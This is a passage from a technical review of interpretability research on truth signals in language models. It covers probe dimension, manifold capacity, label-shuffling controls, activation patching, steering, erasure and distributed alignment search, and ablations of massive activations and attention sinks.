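This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which only the number of coordinates the probe receives matters, but it is only weak evidence against the other versions. The PLS step still had to search the full space at every layer, so early layers with noisier states could have produced worse directions. The score of 0.52 near the input also exaggerates the effect. The last token's hidden state contains little about the rest of the answer there, which is enough to explain the low score without considering dimension. Comparing the middle layers with the best layer, with learning curves at each, would be more informative.

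### Equal inputs from unequal representations

Two probes can receive the same number of coordinates and still receive data with different effective dimensions. Suppose PCA keeps ten directions at each of two layers. At one layer, all ten have variance 10. At the other, the first has variance 91 and the rest have variance 1. The total variance is the same, but the participation ratios, which measure effective dimension, are 10 and 1.2. The experimenter can make both ratios 10 by rescaling the coordinates to equal variance, but this may amplify directions that hold mostly noise. It also helps to report how much of the original variance the ten directions keep, since it may be 90% at one layer and 30% at another.

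A more basic problem is that the experimenter projects the states after the network has computed them. The network computes the states of layer 20 from the full states of layer 19, so any compression or expansion along the way has already had its effect. The projection fixes k but does not change D, the dimension in the causal claim.

A lead that remains at k = 10 with plenty of labels is therefore compatible with both shared depth and non-linear compression. If the lead disappears, that supports the few-labels explanation, provided that k was large enough to hold the signal. If k is too small, every layer scores poorly and the curve is flat whichever explanation is right. Running the test at several values of k, such as 5, 20, 80 and 320, guards against this.

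### Theory on both sides

Theory doesn't settle even the direction of the effect, because two well-developed theories imply opposite answers to what sounds like the same question.

Manifold capacity, which counts how many clouds of hidden states a flat boundary can sort into random groups, is higher when the clouds have fewer dimensions. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* includes an extreme case in which each of P clouds fills an entire D-dimensional subspace of an N-dimensional space. A flat boundary can keep such a cloud on one side only by running parallel to all D of its directions, so the P clouds use up PD dimensions. This leaves P points to sort in N − PD dimensions, which is usually possible when P is below 2(N − PD). The limit is therefore P/N = 2/(1 + 2D). With N = 4,096, a flat boundary can sort about 101 clouds of 40 dimensions, about 390 clouds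 of 10 dimensions, or 8,192 single points.

The theory of few-shot learning asks how well a probe does on new items after seeing m examples of each class. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed it, and Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, set it beside capacity theory. For two clouds of the same size that don't vary along the line between their centres, the signal-to-noise ratio of a class-average probe is roughly

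SNR ≈ ½ · s · √(m · D),

where D is the participation ratio of a cloud and s is the squared distance between the centres divided by the cloud's total variance. The error rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR. With s = 0.2 and five examples per class, clouds of 20 dimensions give an SNR of 1 and an error rate of 16%. Clouds of 80 dimensions give an SNR of 2 and an error rate of 2.3%. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* derives a different error formula with the same tendency. In that formula the participation ratio and the number of training samples appear only as a product, so with the other terms fixed, doubling the dimension is worth as much as doubling the labels.

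This seems to contradict the table of AUCs above, where extra dimensions hurt. But the table adds noise with every dimension, while the few-shot formula spreads a fixed amount of noise over more of them. For a cloud with eigenvalues λ and a difference δ between the class averages, the expected AUC of a difference-of-means probe is roughly

AUC ≈ Φ( |δ|² / √(2(v + (4/n) · Σλ²)) ),

where v is |δ|² times the variance along δ. The estimation noise enters through Σλ², which equals (Σλ)²/PR.

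The formula puts a size on the difference between removing noise and squeezing it into fewer directions. Start with 100 directions of variance 1, classes 2 standard deviations apart, and 100 labels, which gives an AUC of 0.84. Removing 90 directions unrelated to truth lowers the participation ratio to 10 and raises the AUC to 0.91. Now take the same starting point and squeeze the variance of the 99 unrelated directions into nine, so that each has variance 11. The participation ratio falls to about 9, nearly the same as before, but the formula now gives an AUC of about 0.66. The best possible probe stays at 0.92 throughout. (A probe that first rescales every direction to equal variance would avoid most of the loss in the second case.)

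*A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) makes an older argument for low dimension, based on a worst-case bound on how far a classifier's error on new items can exceed its error on the training items. The bound tightens as the number of dimensions falls, so the paper hypothesises that representations with fewer intrinsic dimensions work better for tasks with fewer examples. But the bound is loose. With 10 dimensions and 50 examples per class, it allows a gap of 69 percentage points at 95% confidence.

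Image networks don't support a simple rule either. Li and colleagues report that few-shot accuracy in a trained image network improves through its layers, while the dimension of its object clouds first rises sharply and then falls. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) attributes differences in accuracy across most layers of such networks to an increase in dimension, and those in the human visual cortex to the distance between the centres of the clouds.

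### When a reduction helps in practice

Njaradi and colleagues ask how many dimensions to keep when PCA on unlabelled data is followed by regression on labelled data, which is close to the fixed-dimension test. They find that keeping only a few components is best when unlabelled data is plentiful and labels are few. With many labels, it's best to keep nearly all the components, because the regression can learn from them. It's also best to keep nearly all when both kinds of data are scarce, because PCA can't yet reliably identify the directions that matter. Without regularisation, the error becomes very large when the number of retained dimensions, k, equals the number of labels. A sweep over k at a fixed number of labels can therefore show a dip in performance that has nothing to do with the representation.

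They then tested the idea on Pythia by classifying the sentiment of film reviews from principal components. With 2,000 labels, checkpoints from later in training did best with fewer components. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again, which the simple few-label formula would not predict. They explain that sentiment lines up poorly with the directions of largest variance, so a small set of components misses much of it. The same could easily happen with truth. They found similar behaviour on nine language tasks and in two sizes of Pythia, and corrupting the training labels lowered the best number of components.

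Random projection can also measure readability directly. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) calculate N*, the average number of random dimensions needed to separate two classes with a flat boundary, and define capacity as 2/N*. This measure requires no trained probe or test set. For scale, 256 items with random labels would need about 128 dimensions.

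The model tested, Ministral 3 8B, worked through 256 nested expressions of "and", "or" and "xor", writing down the value of each part as it went. The capacity for a part's value spiked just before the model wrote that value, then dropped to near the random level. A trained probe's accuracy, however, stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two parts. So a trained probe can still read a value that is no longer separable in a small number of random dimensions. A study of truth signals that reports only probe AUC could miss such a change.

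The experiment also has some bearing on the causal claim. Chun and colleagues took these measurements at one layer, so depth did not vary. Separability rose and fell sharply during the solution, while both the intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio stayed around 10. This is a hint that separability can change without a comparable change in dimension, although these were the values of logical expressions, and the truth of factual statements may behave differently.

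### Controls

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the reduction, should bring the AUC to about 0.5 at every layer. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the test items into training. With paired data such as TruthfulQA, the shuffle should swap labels within each question, so every question keeps one correct and one incorrect answer.

A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang is more demanding. The experimenter gives each subject, such as a city, a random label that stays the same in every statement about it, then tests the probe on new statements about the same subjects. A probe in k dimensions can usually fit random labels for about 2k single points, which suggests that it could memorise about 20 cities in ten dimensions and about 8,000 in 4,096. The probe's accuracy on real truth labels should exceed its accuracy on the control by a similar margin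 at each layer. Otherwise, the depth profile may partly reflect how well each layer identifies cities.

Cho and colleagues used grouped folds, which kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. They also trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on reworded answers to unseen questions, where it scored 0.926. The rewording was light, mostly prefixes such as "To be precise", so this tests small changes of form but hardly tests paraphrase. Choosing k or the layer on the test folds would also inflate the result. When they moved the choice of k into an inner loop, the AUC changed by 0.005 in Qwen2-7B and rose by 0.026 in GPT-2-Large.

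None of this protects against a feature that correlates with the label in the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40, and a shuffled-label test gave p < 0.0002. But each kind of problem came from its own benchmark, so a probe that only detected the benchmark would have scored the same.

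Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Their conclusion that the whole separation came from format goes too far, because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same label in their data, so removing one was bound to remove the other. The experiment does show that we can't tell what the probe is reading just from a score that rises cleanly with depth, even if it reaches 100%.

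The remedy is to build the data so that every template, topic and length has equal numbers of true and false statements. Cho and colleagues found that a probe using only length reached 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Another of their datasets, HaluEval, looks more doubtful. Probes on even the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.98 on it, against 0.58 on science questions, and such a weak model is unlikely to encode the correct answer to nearly every question. A language model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, so the probes may well be detecting how the answers were written.

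Another useful control is to train the same k-dimensional probe on an irrelevant property, such as which of two balanced templates a statement uses, and plot its AUC beside the AUC for truth. If both rise over the same layers, the improvement isn't specific to truth.

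## Activation patching and steering along the truth direction

A probe on stored hidden states can show that truth is readable, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing a hidden state during a run and seeing whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying a state from one run into another, and steering does it by adding a fixed vector.

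### Patching one pair of statements

Activation patching can use a pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is Paris. This statement is:" and the same text with "Rome" in place of "Paris". A few labelled examples go before each prompt so that the model continues with TRUE or FALSE.

1. Run the Paris prompt and store the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Run the Rome prompt and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).
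3. Run the Rome prompt again, but at one layer, replace the state of one token with the stored state from the same place in the Paris run. The later layers now compute from the replacement.
4. Record the same difference again, along with the score of a truth probe further downstream.
5. Repeat for every layer and token.

Suppose the difference is +3 for Paris, −2 for Rome and +2 for Rome with the patch. The patch has closed (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 80% of the gap. About six tokens run from the differing word to the colon, so a 32-layer model needs about 6 × 32 = 192 patched runs per pair. Patches before the differing word should change nothing, because those tokens have the same states in both runs, so any change there would suggest a bug in the code.

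The downstream probe should read a later token than the one patched. The residual stream is a running sum, so the copied content is still present at the patched token several layers later, and a probe there would detect it even if no later layer had used it.

The full stop is a good token to patch because it is the same in both statements, so any difference between its two states must have come from other tokens through attention. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that when the sentences ended on the differing word instead, the average AUC at the embedding layer, before the model had computed anything, was 0.534 rather than 0.500. A full probe's lead over a single direction also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, so the word itself made the truth signal look almost one-dimensional.

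### Where truth information sits

Marks and Tegmark ran this experiment on LLaMA-2-13B with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a true version about Toronto. Patches had a large effect at three groups of states. The first was at the name of the city, where the patch makes later layers process the city as Toronto. The last was at the end of the prompt, where the states already encode the answer and the model's output step turns them directly into words like "true" and "TRUE".

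The middle group was at the statement's last word and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these states represent whether the whole statement is true, and they used states from this group for their probes. This is plausible, but patching copies everything in a state, so the same effect could occur if the full stop held "Toronto" and "Canada" separately for later layers to compare. Copying the full stop's state from a true statement about Japan would help distinguish these explanations. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the middle group appeared for cities but not for Spanish translations, so the location can depend on the kind of statement.

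### Which component writes the truth direction

Attention and the MLP both add their outputs to the residual stream, so the separation between true and false statements along a fixed direction v is a sum too. A component with output c contributes

gap = (average of v · c over true statements) − (average of v · c over false ones).

Both statements start from the same vector at the full stop, so their total separation at any layer is the sum of the gaps from all components up to that layer.

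*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* applies this accounting to 14 small models. Truth was most readable between about 36% and 63% of depth. At that peak, truth was more readable from the attention output than from the MLP output in every model, but in four of them the difference was below 0.03, the smallest the paper counts as real.

The paper also reports the effect of switching off the MLPs or attention in the three layers after the peak. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC normally drops from 0.69 to 0.55 over these layers. With the MLPs off it rose to 0.74, and with attention off it fell to 0.53. Switching off the MLPs improved the AUC in all nine models tested, by 0.05 to 0.21 according to the paper's table.

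Erasing the truth signal is at most part of what MLPs do. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching them off raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82 for a newly fitted direction, but only to 0.76 for the original one, so part of the recovered signal lies along a different direction. Removing only the part of the MLP's output that lies along the truth direction improved readability in 17 of 18 cases, but by just 0.014 on average. Removing the rest of the output made truth less readable downstream in three of six models, so later layers seem to use some of it.

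The choice of v can also distort a component's measured effect. With a direction fitted on a layer's output, the MLP appeared to support truth in that layer and oppose it in the next. When the direction was fitted at another layer, the reversal moved with the fitting layer. This happens because the layer's output includes the MLP's own contribution, which biases the fitted direction towards that contribution. With directions fitted just before the MLP, the MLP's contribution mostly opposed truth even in its own layer, while attention's contribution supported truth. Experimenters should therefore fit the direction on states that exclude the component under test.

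### Patching changes content, not dimension

Swapping the full-stop states of 500 true statements with those of their 500 false partners at one layer makes each run continue from its partner's state, but the set of 1,000 vectors stays the same. Its participation ratio, intrinsic dimension and matrix entropy are therefore unchanged. Steering by adding one vector to every state shifts all the states equally, so the participation ratio and the distances between neighbours also stay the same.

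Neither method therefore sets D, the dimension in the causal claim. A positive result shows that later layers use something in the patched states, but not what caused it to be there. A negative result wouldn't be evidence against compression as the cause, because a model might not use everything a probe can read.

### Steering

Marks and Tegmark steered with directions from several probes and tested them on Spanish translations. They scaled each vector so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by its own probe. They then measured how far P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) moved towards its value for actual statements with the opposite truth value, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch.

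| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two city probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model one steered far better than the other. Logistic regression can adjust the direction of its weights to reduce interference from other features. This helps it classify statements as true or false, but the weights then poorly reflect how the states of true and false statements differ.

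The "likely text" directions come from non-factual passages that end in a probable or an improbable word. Probes trained on these passages did worse than chance on some truth datasets, but the difference-of-means direction still steered the 13B model strongly. This may be because true translations also tend to be probable text, though Marks and Tegmark left the question open. A large steering effect is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

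Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B while it wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA questions. They trained a probe on 200 questions, added its weight vector to every token's state at layer 20, and scored the answers to the other 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", a swing of 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction and along one perpendicular to the probe's each changed the error rate by less than a point.

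This is decent evidence that the direction influences answers in Qwen2-7B, although about half of the swing comes from making the model worse. The scoring was also crude. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones, so a change in wording alone could change the measured accuracy.

The evidence from the five other models is more uneven, with error rates swinging by between 2.8 and 10.0 points. The smallest swing, 2.8 points, was in Gemma-2-2B, where the right-angle control moved the error rate by 4.5 points in the opposite direction. Cho and colleagues subtract the control's effect from the truth direction's effect and report a "specificity" of 7.3 points, which counts the control's movement in favour of the truth direction. With 617 answers per setting, the difference between two independent error rates would typically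 vary by about 2.8 points by chance, which is as large as the whole effect in Gemma.

Ravfogel and colleagues used steering to test their theory that models track whether the preceding text is true. They had Llama-3-8B complete facts about which language a person speaks. The correct word was 4.55 times less likely after two false statements than after true ones. They then subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones, multiplied the difference by three, and added it to every state at layer 11. The probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after false statements. This fits the theory, but three times the natural difference is a large change, and a comparison with an unrelated direction of the same length would make the result more convincing.

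### Erasure and distributed alignment search

Cho and colleagues also removed the truth direction from stored states using RLACE, a method that searches for the direction whose removal most worsens the performance of linear classifiers. Across five models, the AUC fell from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51.

They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. That is right for linear probes, but the test scored only a probe, so it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the direction. It also can't show how many dimensions the signal has. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which implies that if two classes have the same average, a linear classifier trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess. Suppose the averages of true and false statements differ in eight coordinates. The difference is still a single vector, and removing that direction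 makes the averages equal in all eight. Cho and colleagues also note that erasure succeeds with one direction whether the mechanism has one dimension or eight.

An older method, INLP, repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction. After 32 removals, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75, probably because each classifier partly fits noise in the training data and so misses the exact difference between the averages. The number of removals is therefore not a count of the signal's dimensions.

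Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the only one of their three methods that varies the number of dimensions. It works as follows:

1. Pair the state h₁ of an incorrect answer with the state h₂ of a correct one.
2. Pick k directions at right angles to each other, as the columns of a matrix R.
3. Swap in the correct answer's coordinates along those directions and leave the rest alone: h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁).
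4. Give the result to whatever reads the state, and adjust R until the prediction becomes the one that belongs to h₂.
5. Test R on new pairs, then repeat with another k.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version of DAS, in which the rest of the model processes the state in step 4 and the experimenter trains R on the model's output. Cho and colleagues instead ran DAS on stored states with a probe in place of the rest of the model, so their result is about what flips the probe's output.

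| Model | AUC with k = 1 | Best AUC | k at the best AUC | AUC with k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 5 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.784 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 3 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 3 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 3 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the causal effect takes up at most five dimensions. But scores barely change with the number of dimensions, and a single dimension comes within 0.011 of the best score in every model. They give no error bars for DAS. In their PLS sweep, scores for these models with up to five dimensions varied between folds by as much as 0.028, so the exact number of dimensions at which each score peaks probably means little. For a linear classifier with weights w, one dimension is always enough, because swapping the coordinate along w gives the incorrect state exactly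 the score of the correct one.

Even a firm bound of five dimensions would apply only to the truth signal. The whole cloud can shrink while the signal's rank stays the same. Cho and colleagues ran these interventions at one layer per model, so their results also can't show whether the signal became more readable as the cloud shrank.

### How a patch can mislead

Patching part of a state can create one that the model would never produce. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that exhaustive coordinate patching creates states outside the natural region for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods,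 including DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, and all three produced states outside the natural range.

This departure can be harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore, but it can also trigger computation that never happens on ordinary text. Partial patches can change the intrinsic dimension too. For example, randomly swapping first coordinates among points on a circle scatters them over a square, which raises their intrinsic dimension from 1 to 2 but leaves their participation ratio at 2.

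Steering can also push hidden states far outside their usual range. Cho and colleagues added vectors up to a quarter as long as a typical hidden state. In Qwen2-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation along a random direction is at most about a sixtieth of a typical hidden state's length, so the strongest random control moved states by 15 standard deviations or more. It had almost no effect, presumably because later layers barely use most directions. A direction that the model uses for something else, such as topic, would therefore be a harder control to beat than a random one.

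A different problem arises when the experimenter searches for a direction that changes the output, as in DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose true and false statements sit at +2 and −2 along a direction d that no later component reads. Every natural state sits at 0 along a second direction e, which later components would react to. The search may return v = (d + e)/√2. Patching a false statement along v then adds 2d + 2e, which moves it from −2 to 0 along d and from 0 to 2 along e. The output changes because of the shift along e, a direction that is dormant on natural text.

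The direction v separates true from false perfectly and changes the output, so it passes a probing test and a patching test even though the model never used it to represent truth. An experimenter can catch this by patching d and e separately. Patching d doesn't change the output, and neither does patching e, because e has the same value in both statements. Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside MLPs, whose final matrix discards many directions, and argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring, because most truth experiments patch the residual stream.

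The size of an effect also depends on the output measure. Suppose TRUE and FALSE are the only possible answers. Raising log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) from −4 to −1 increases P(TRUE) by 25 percentage points, from 2% to 27%, and the model still answers FALSE. Raising it from −1 to +2 is the same change in log-odds, but it increases P(TRUE) by 61 points and flips the answer. Counting flipped answers would show no effect in the first case and a complete effect in the second. It is best to choose one measure in advance and use it at every layer.

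### A map to compare with the dimension profile

Activation patching helps test the causal claim mainly by locating the layers where the model writes truth information into its activations. An experimenter can then compare these with the layers where the dimension of the representations falls. Both measurements should use the same statements and the same token.

The map can also show why the AUC rises. If the true and false statements each have a roughly normal spread s along the truth direction,

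AUC ≈ Φ( gap / (√2 · s) ),

where gap is now the total separation at that layer. With a gap of 2 and a spread of 2, the AUC is 0.76. Doubling the gap raises it to 0.92, and so does halving the spread. In the first case a component has written more truth information. In the second, something has compressed the states along the truth direction, although the participation ratio may barely register it. Halving the spread along one direction of a round 20-dimensional cloud lowers the ratio only from 20 to 19.4.

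Ravfogel and colleagues found that truth was most readable at layer 11 of Llama-3-8B, and that steering there changed the output. That layer lies inside the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found, so the model seems to have a readable and usable truth signal well before the dimension of its representations falls. This comparison is rough and only a hint, because the two studies used different texts. If the result holds on matched data, the later fall in dimension can't have created the signal, though it could still help preserve it.

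If the two maps instead showed truth being written just as dimension falls, the result would be harder to interpret, because the same attention outputs could be writing truth and reducing dimension. The experimenter would have to block each process separately to find out.

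## Changing the dimension of hidden states in a trained model

Patching and steering do not change the dimension of a set of hidden states. An experimenter can change it in a trained model by stopping a component from compressing the states, or by compressing them directly at one layer and running the later layers on the result. Researchers have stopped components from compressing in language models, but did not check whether truth stayed readable. Compressing the states directly to study truth signals is still a proposal, although several groups have tried parts of this method for other purposes.

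### One token that forces low entropy

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced one kind of compression to a single token. In many models, every prompt begins with the same marker token. In the early layers its hidden state can become a massive activation, hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. In six models, matrix entropy dropped at the layers where this happened. Changes in the length of the token's hidden state from one layer to the next correlated with changes in entropy at about −0.9.

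The low entropy follows from the token's size alone. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Matrix entropy depends on the squared singular values of the matrix that has one row per token. The largest of them, σ₁², is at least the sum of the squared components of all the rows along any one direction. Choosing the direction of the first token gives

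σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the largest has a share of at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R). Entropy is highest when the remaining r − 1 values share the rest equally (r is the rank of the matrix), so as long as p is at least 1/r,

H ≤ −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) + (1−p) log(r−1).

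If 101 tokens have states of length 1, all at right angles to one another, their entropy is log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits, which corresponds to 101 dimensions. Stretching the first state to length 100 while leaving the other hundred unchanged gives M = 10,000, R = 100, α = 0 and p = 0.990, so entropy falls to 0.15 bits, or 1.1 dimensions.

In Pythia-410M, the bound nearly matched the measured entropy in the layers with a massive activation. Only the ratio of M to R matters much, and Gemma-7B reaches a high ratio by shrinking the norms of the other tokens instead of increasing the norm of the first.

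### The ablation in Llama-3-8B

To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the output of one MLP for the first token only. In Llama-3-8B, deleting the output of the first layer's MLP was enough.

| Quantity in the later layers | Intact model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Length of the first token's state | Over 100 times that of other tokens | Within twice that of other tokens |
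| Share of heads with an attention sink on the first token | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of the text. Here, a head counted as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention on average.

This is good evidence that the massive activation causes the low entropy. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. It is less clear how much dimension the ablation restored. If the entropies for Llama are in bits, the ablation raised the number of dimensions the tokens occupy from 1.01 to only about 1.4. But the captions also call the plotted quantity normalised entropy, in which case the ablated model's entropy of 0.5 would be half the maximum, or about 10 dimensions for a prompt of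 100 tokens.

### Why this doesn't settle the question about truth

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report probe results or language-modelling loss for the ablated model. They trained linear probes at every layer of intact models, on multiple-choice questions and sentiment, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of model depth. They suggest that compression makes features easier for a linear probe to read. Rerunning the same probes on the ablated Llama would have tested this with fairly little work, though even a clear change in AUC would have been hard to interpret.

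One reason is that the ablation also removed the attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy can put its weight on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Without that sink, the head has to copy content from other tokens. Attention also carries truth information to the full stop, so the change in attention could alter the AUC regardless of what happened to the dimension.

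Changing the dimension of hidden states may also just make the model worse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks degraded performance, while moderately weakening them improved it. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work by Owen and colleagues in which suppressing massive activations did not harm every model.

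The other reason is that the ablation changes the dimension of one prompt's tokens, while truth probes compare the last tokens of many prompts. In the example with 101 tokens, entropy collapsed without any change to the last token, so a probe on that token would have scored the same. The first token can attend only to itself, so its state doesn't vary between prompts that begin with the marker. Its size doesn't directly affect the other tokens either. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation turns massive states into sparse, nearly constant vectors before attention uses them. The ablation can therefore affect the last tokens only by changing attention, which could raise or lower their dimension.

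A proposed improvement to the experiment would compare three runs on the same true and false statements: the intact model, the ablated model, and a model that keeps the massive activation but loses the sinks, because other tokens are blocked from attending to the token that carries it. If the AUC changes as much in the third run as in the ablated model, the sinks are probably responsible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which sinks persisted although entropy had risen, and these would provide the opposite case, in which the massive activation is lost but the sinks remain. The experimenter should also measure the participation ratio of the last tokens across statements in every run. If the ablation barely changes this ratio, the result has no bearing on the claim that compression causes the truth signal.

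*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that is a useful template, because a truth probe would be easy to add. The experiment fixes the three largest coordinates at every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, either at zero or at their median for that layer, then measures attention and loss. As a control, it does the same with three random coordinates. Fixing coordinates at the median is gentler than zeroing them, because it keeps the constant part of the massive activation and removes only the variation.

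### Compressing the states by hand

The reverse approach is to impose a lower dimension early in the network and see whether truth becomes easier to read later. As a test of truth signals, the following recipe is a proposal:

1. At an early layer, collect the full-stop states of many unlabelled statements. Compute their mean μ and their top k principal components.
2. Run new statements through the model. At the same layer and token, replace each state h with h′ = μ + g · P(h − μ), where P projects onto the k components and g is a scaling factor.
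3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure the dimension again at each of them.
4. Train new probes on the later layers, with several numbers of labels, and compare them with probes from an unedited run.

The projection can't add linearly readable information at the edited layer, so any improvement has to come from how later layers process the compressed states.

The factor g restores the size that the projection removes. Each later layer reads a normalised copy of the state but adds its output to the unnormalised state, so if the state had shrunk, those additions would have more influence. Setting g to the square root of the ratio of original to kept variance restores the average squared length. Restoring each state to its own original length instead is risky. If the deleted parts tend to be longer for false statements, individual rescaling would carry that difference into the kept directions,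 where a linear probe could find it. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues shows how dividing by length can create a truth direction in this way.

Editing only the full stop leaves the earlier tokens intact, so later layers can use attention to recover what the projection deleted. Editing every token prevents this but damages the model more. An experimenter who takes this second approach should still leave the first token unedited and exclude it from the PCA. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component of Pythia-160M explains about 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 5, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained copies. Massive activations are the likely cause, and a projection fitted to this data would use its top direction to preserve the first token, which has nothing to do with truth.

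The same measurements show why the experimenter must read and edit the same version of the hidden state. The first component's share drops from 64% after the last layer to 6% after the final normalisation. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns that a common software option returns the normalised version as the last entry for models of Pythia's type. Anyone who confused the two versions would see a large change in dimension and could attribute it to a layer when the normalisation caused it.

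### How far a projection lowers the dimension

Cutting the rank to k can leave the participation ratio almost unchanged. If the projection keeps a share f of the variance, it multiplies the ratio's numerator by f² and does not increase the denominator, so the new ratio is at least f² times the old one.

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) provides a check from image classification. The last features of a ResNet18 had 512 dimensions and a participation ratio of 9.8. Keeping 95% of the variance took 16 components and lowered the ratio only to 8.8, about the lowest value the bound allows. Halving the ratio requires discarding at least 29% of the variance.

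Language models may not tolerate having their hidden states projected onto fewer dimensions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that projecting GPT-2's final-layer states onto 32 principal components, with the mean preserved, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Each of the six models in the paper needed to keep 70–90% of its width. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports similar damage from projections in the middle of GPT-2. After one early block, two of the model's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance.

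The edit closest to the recipe comes from research on privacy. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) replaced a middle-layer state with its projection onto the 128 directions to which the loss was most sensitive, rather than onto principal components, and let the rest of the model run. Keeping only these directions changed the next-token predictions by 5 to 10 nats, while removing only these directions changed them by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven because the first edit keeps 128 dimensions and the second keeps thousands. Bell also didn't add the mean back, so some of the damage may come from losing it.

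These results come from ordinary text, which varies far more than a set of short factual statements. PCA fitted to the hidden states at the full stops of similar statements could probably keep most of the variance with a much smaller k. The experimenter should still measure the language-modelling loss, both on ordinary text and on text that follows the statements, and distrust the AUC at any k where the loss rises sharply.

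The edit can be made gradual by shrinking the discarded directions by a factor s instead of deleting them. For example, if 100 directions each have variance 1 and ten are left alone, shrinking the other 90 with s = 0.5 lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 68. The ratio is 18 at s = 0.2 and 10 at s = 0. An effect of dimension should grow steadily as s decreases, while a sudden change in AUC near s = 0 might only mean that the model had stopped working normally.

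### Controls for the projection

Suppose the states occupy 510 of 4,096 dimensions. Ten large directions hold half of the variance and 500 small ones hold the other half, with each group sharing its half equally. Keeping only the ten large directions lowers the participation ratio from 39 to 10, but it also removes half of the variance, so the experimenter needs to know whether a change in AUC came from the lower dimension or from the lost variance.

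| Edit | Ratio afterwards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ten largest components | 10 | The main edit |
| Delete a random 2,048-dimensional subspace | About 39 | Removes as much variance without compressing |
| Delete random components until half the variance is gone | About 20 | Deletes information and compresses less |
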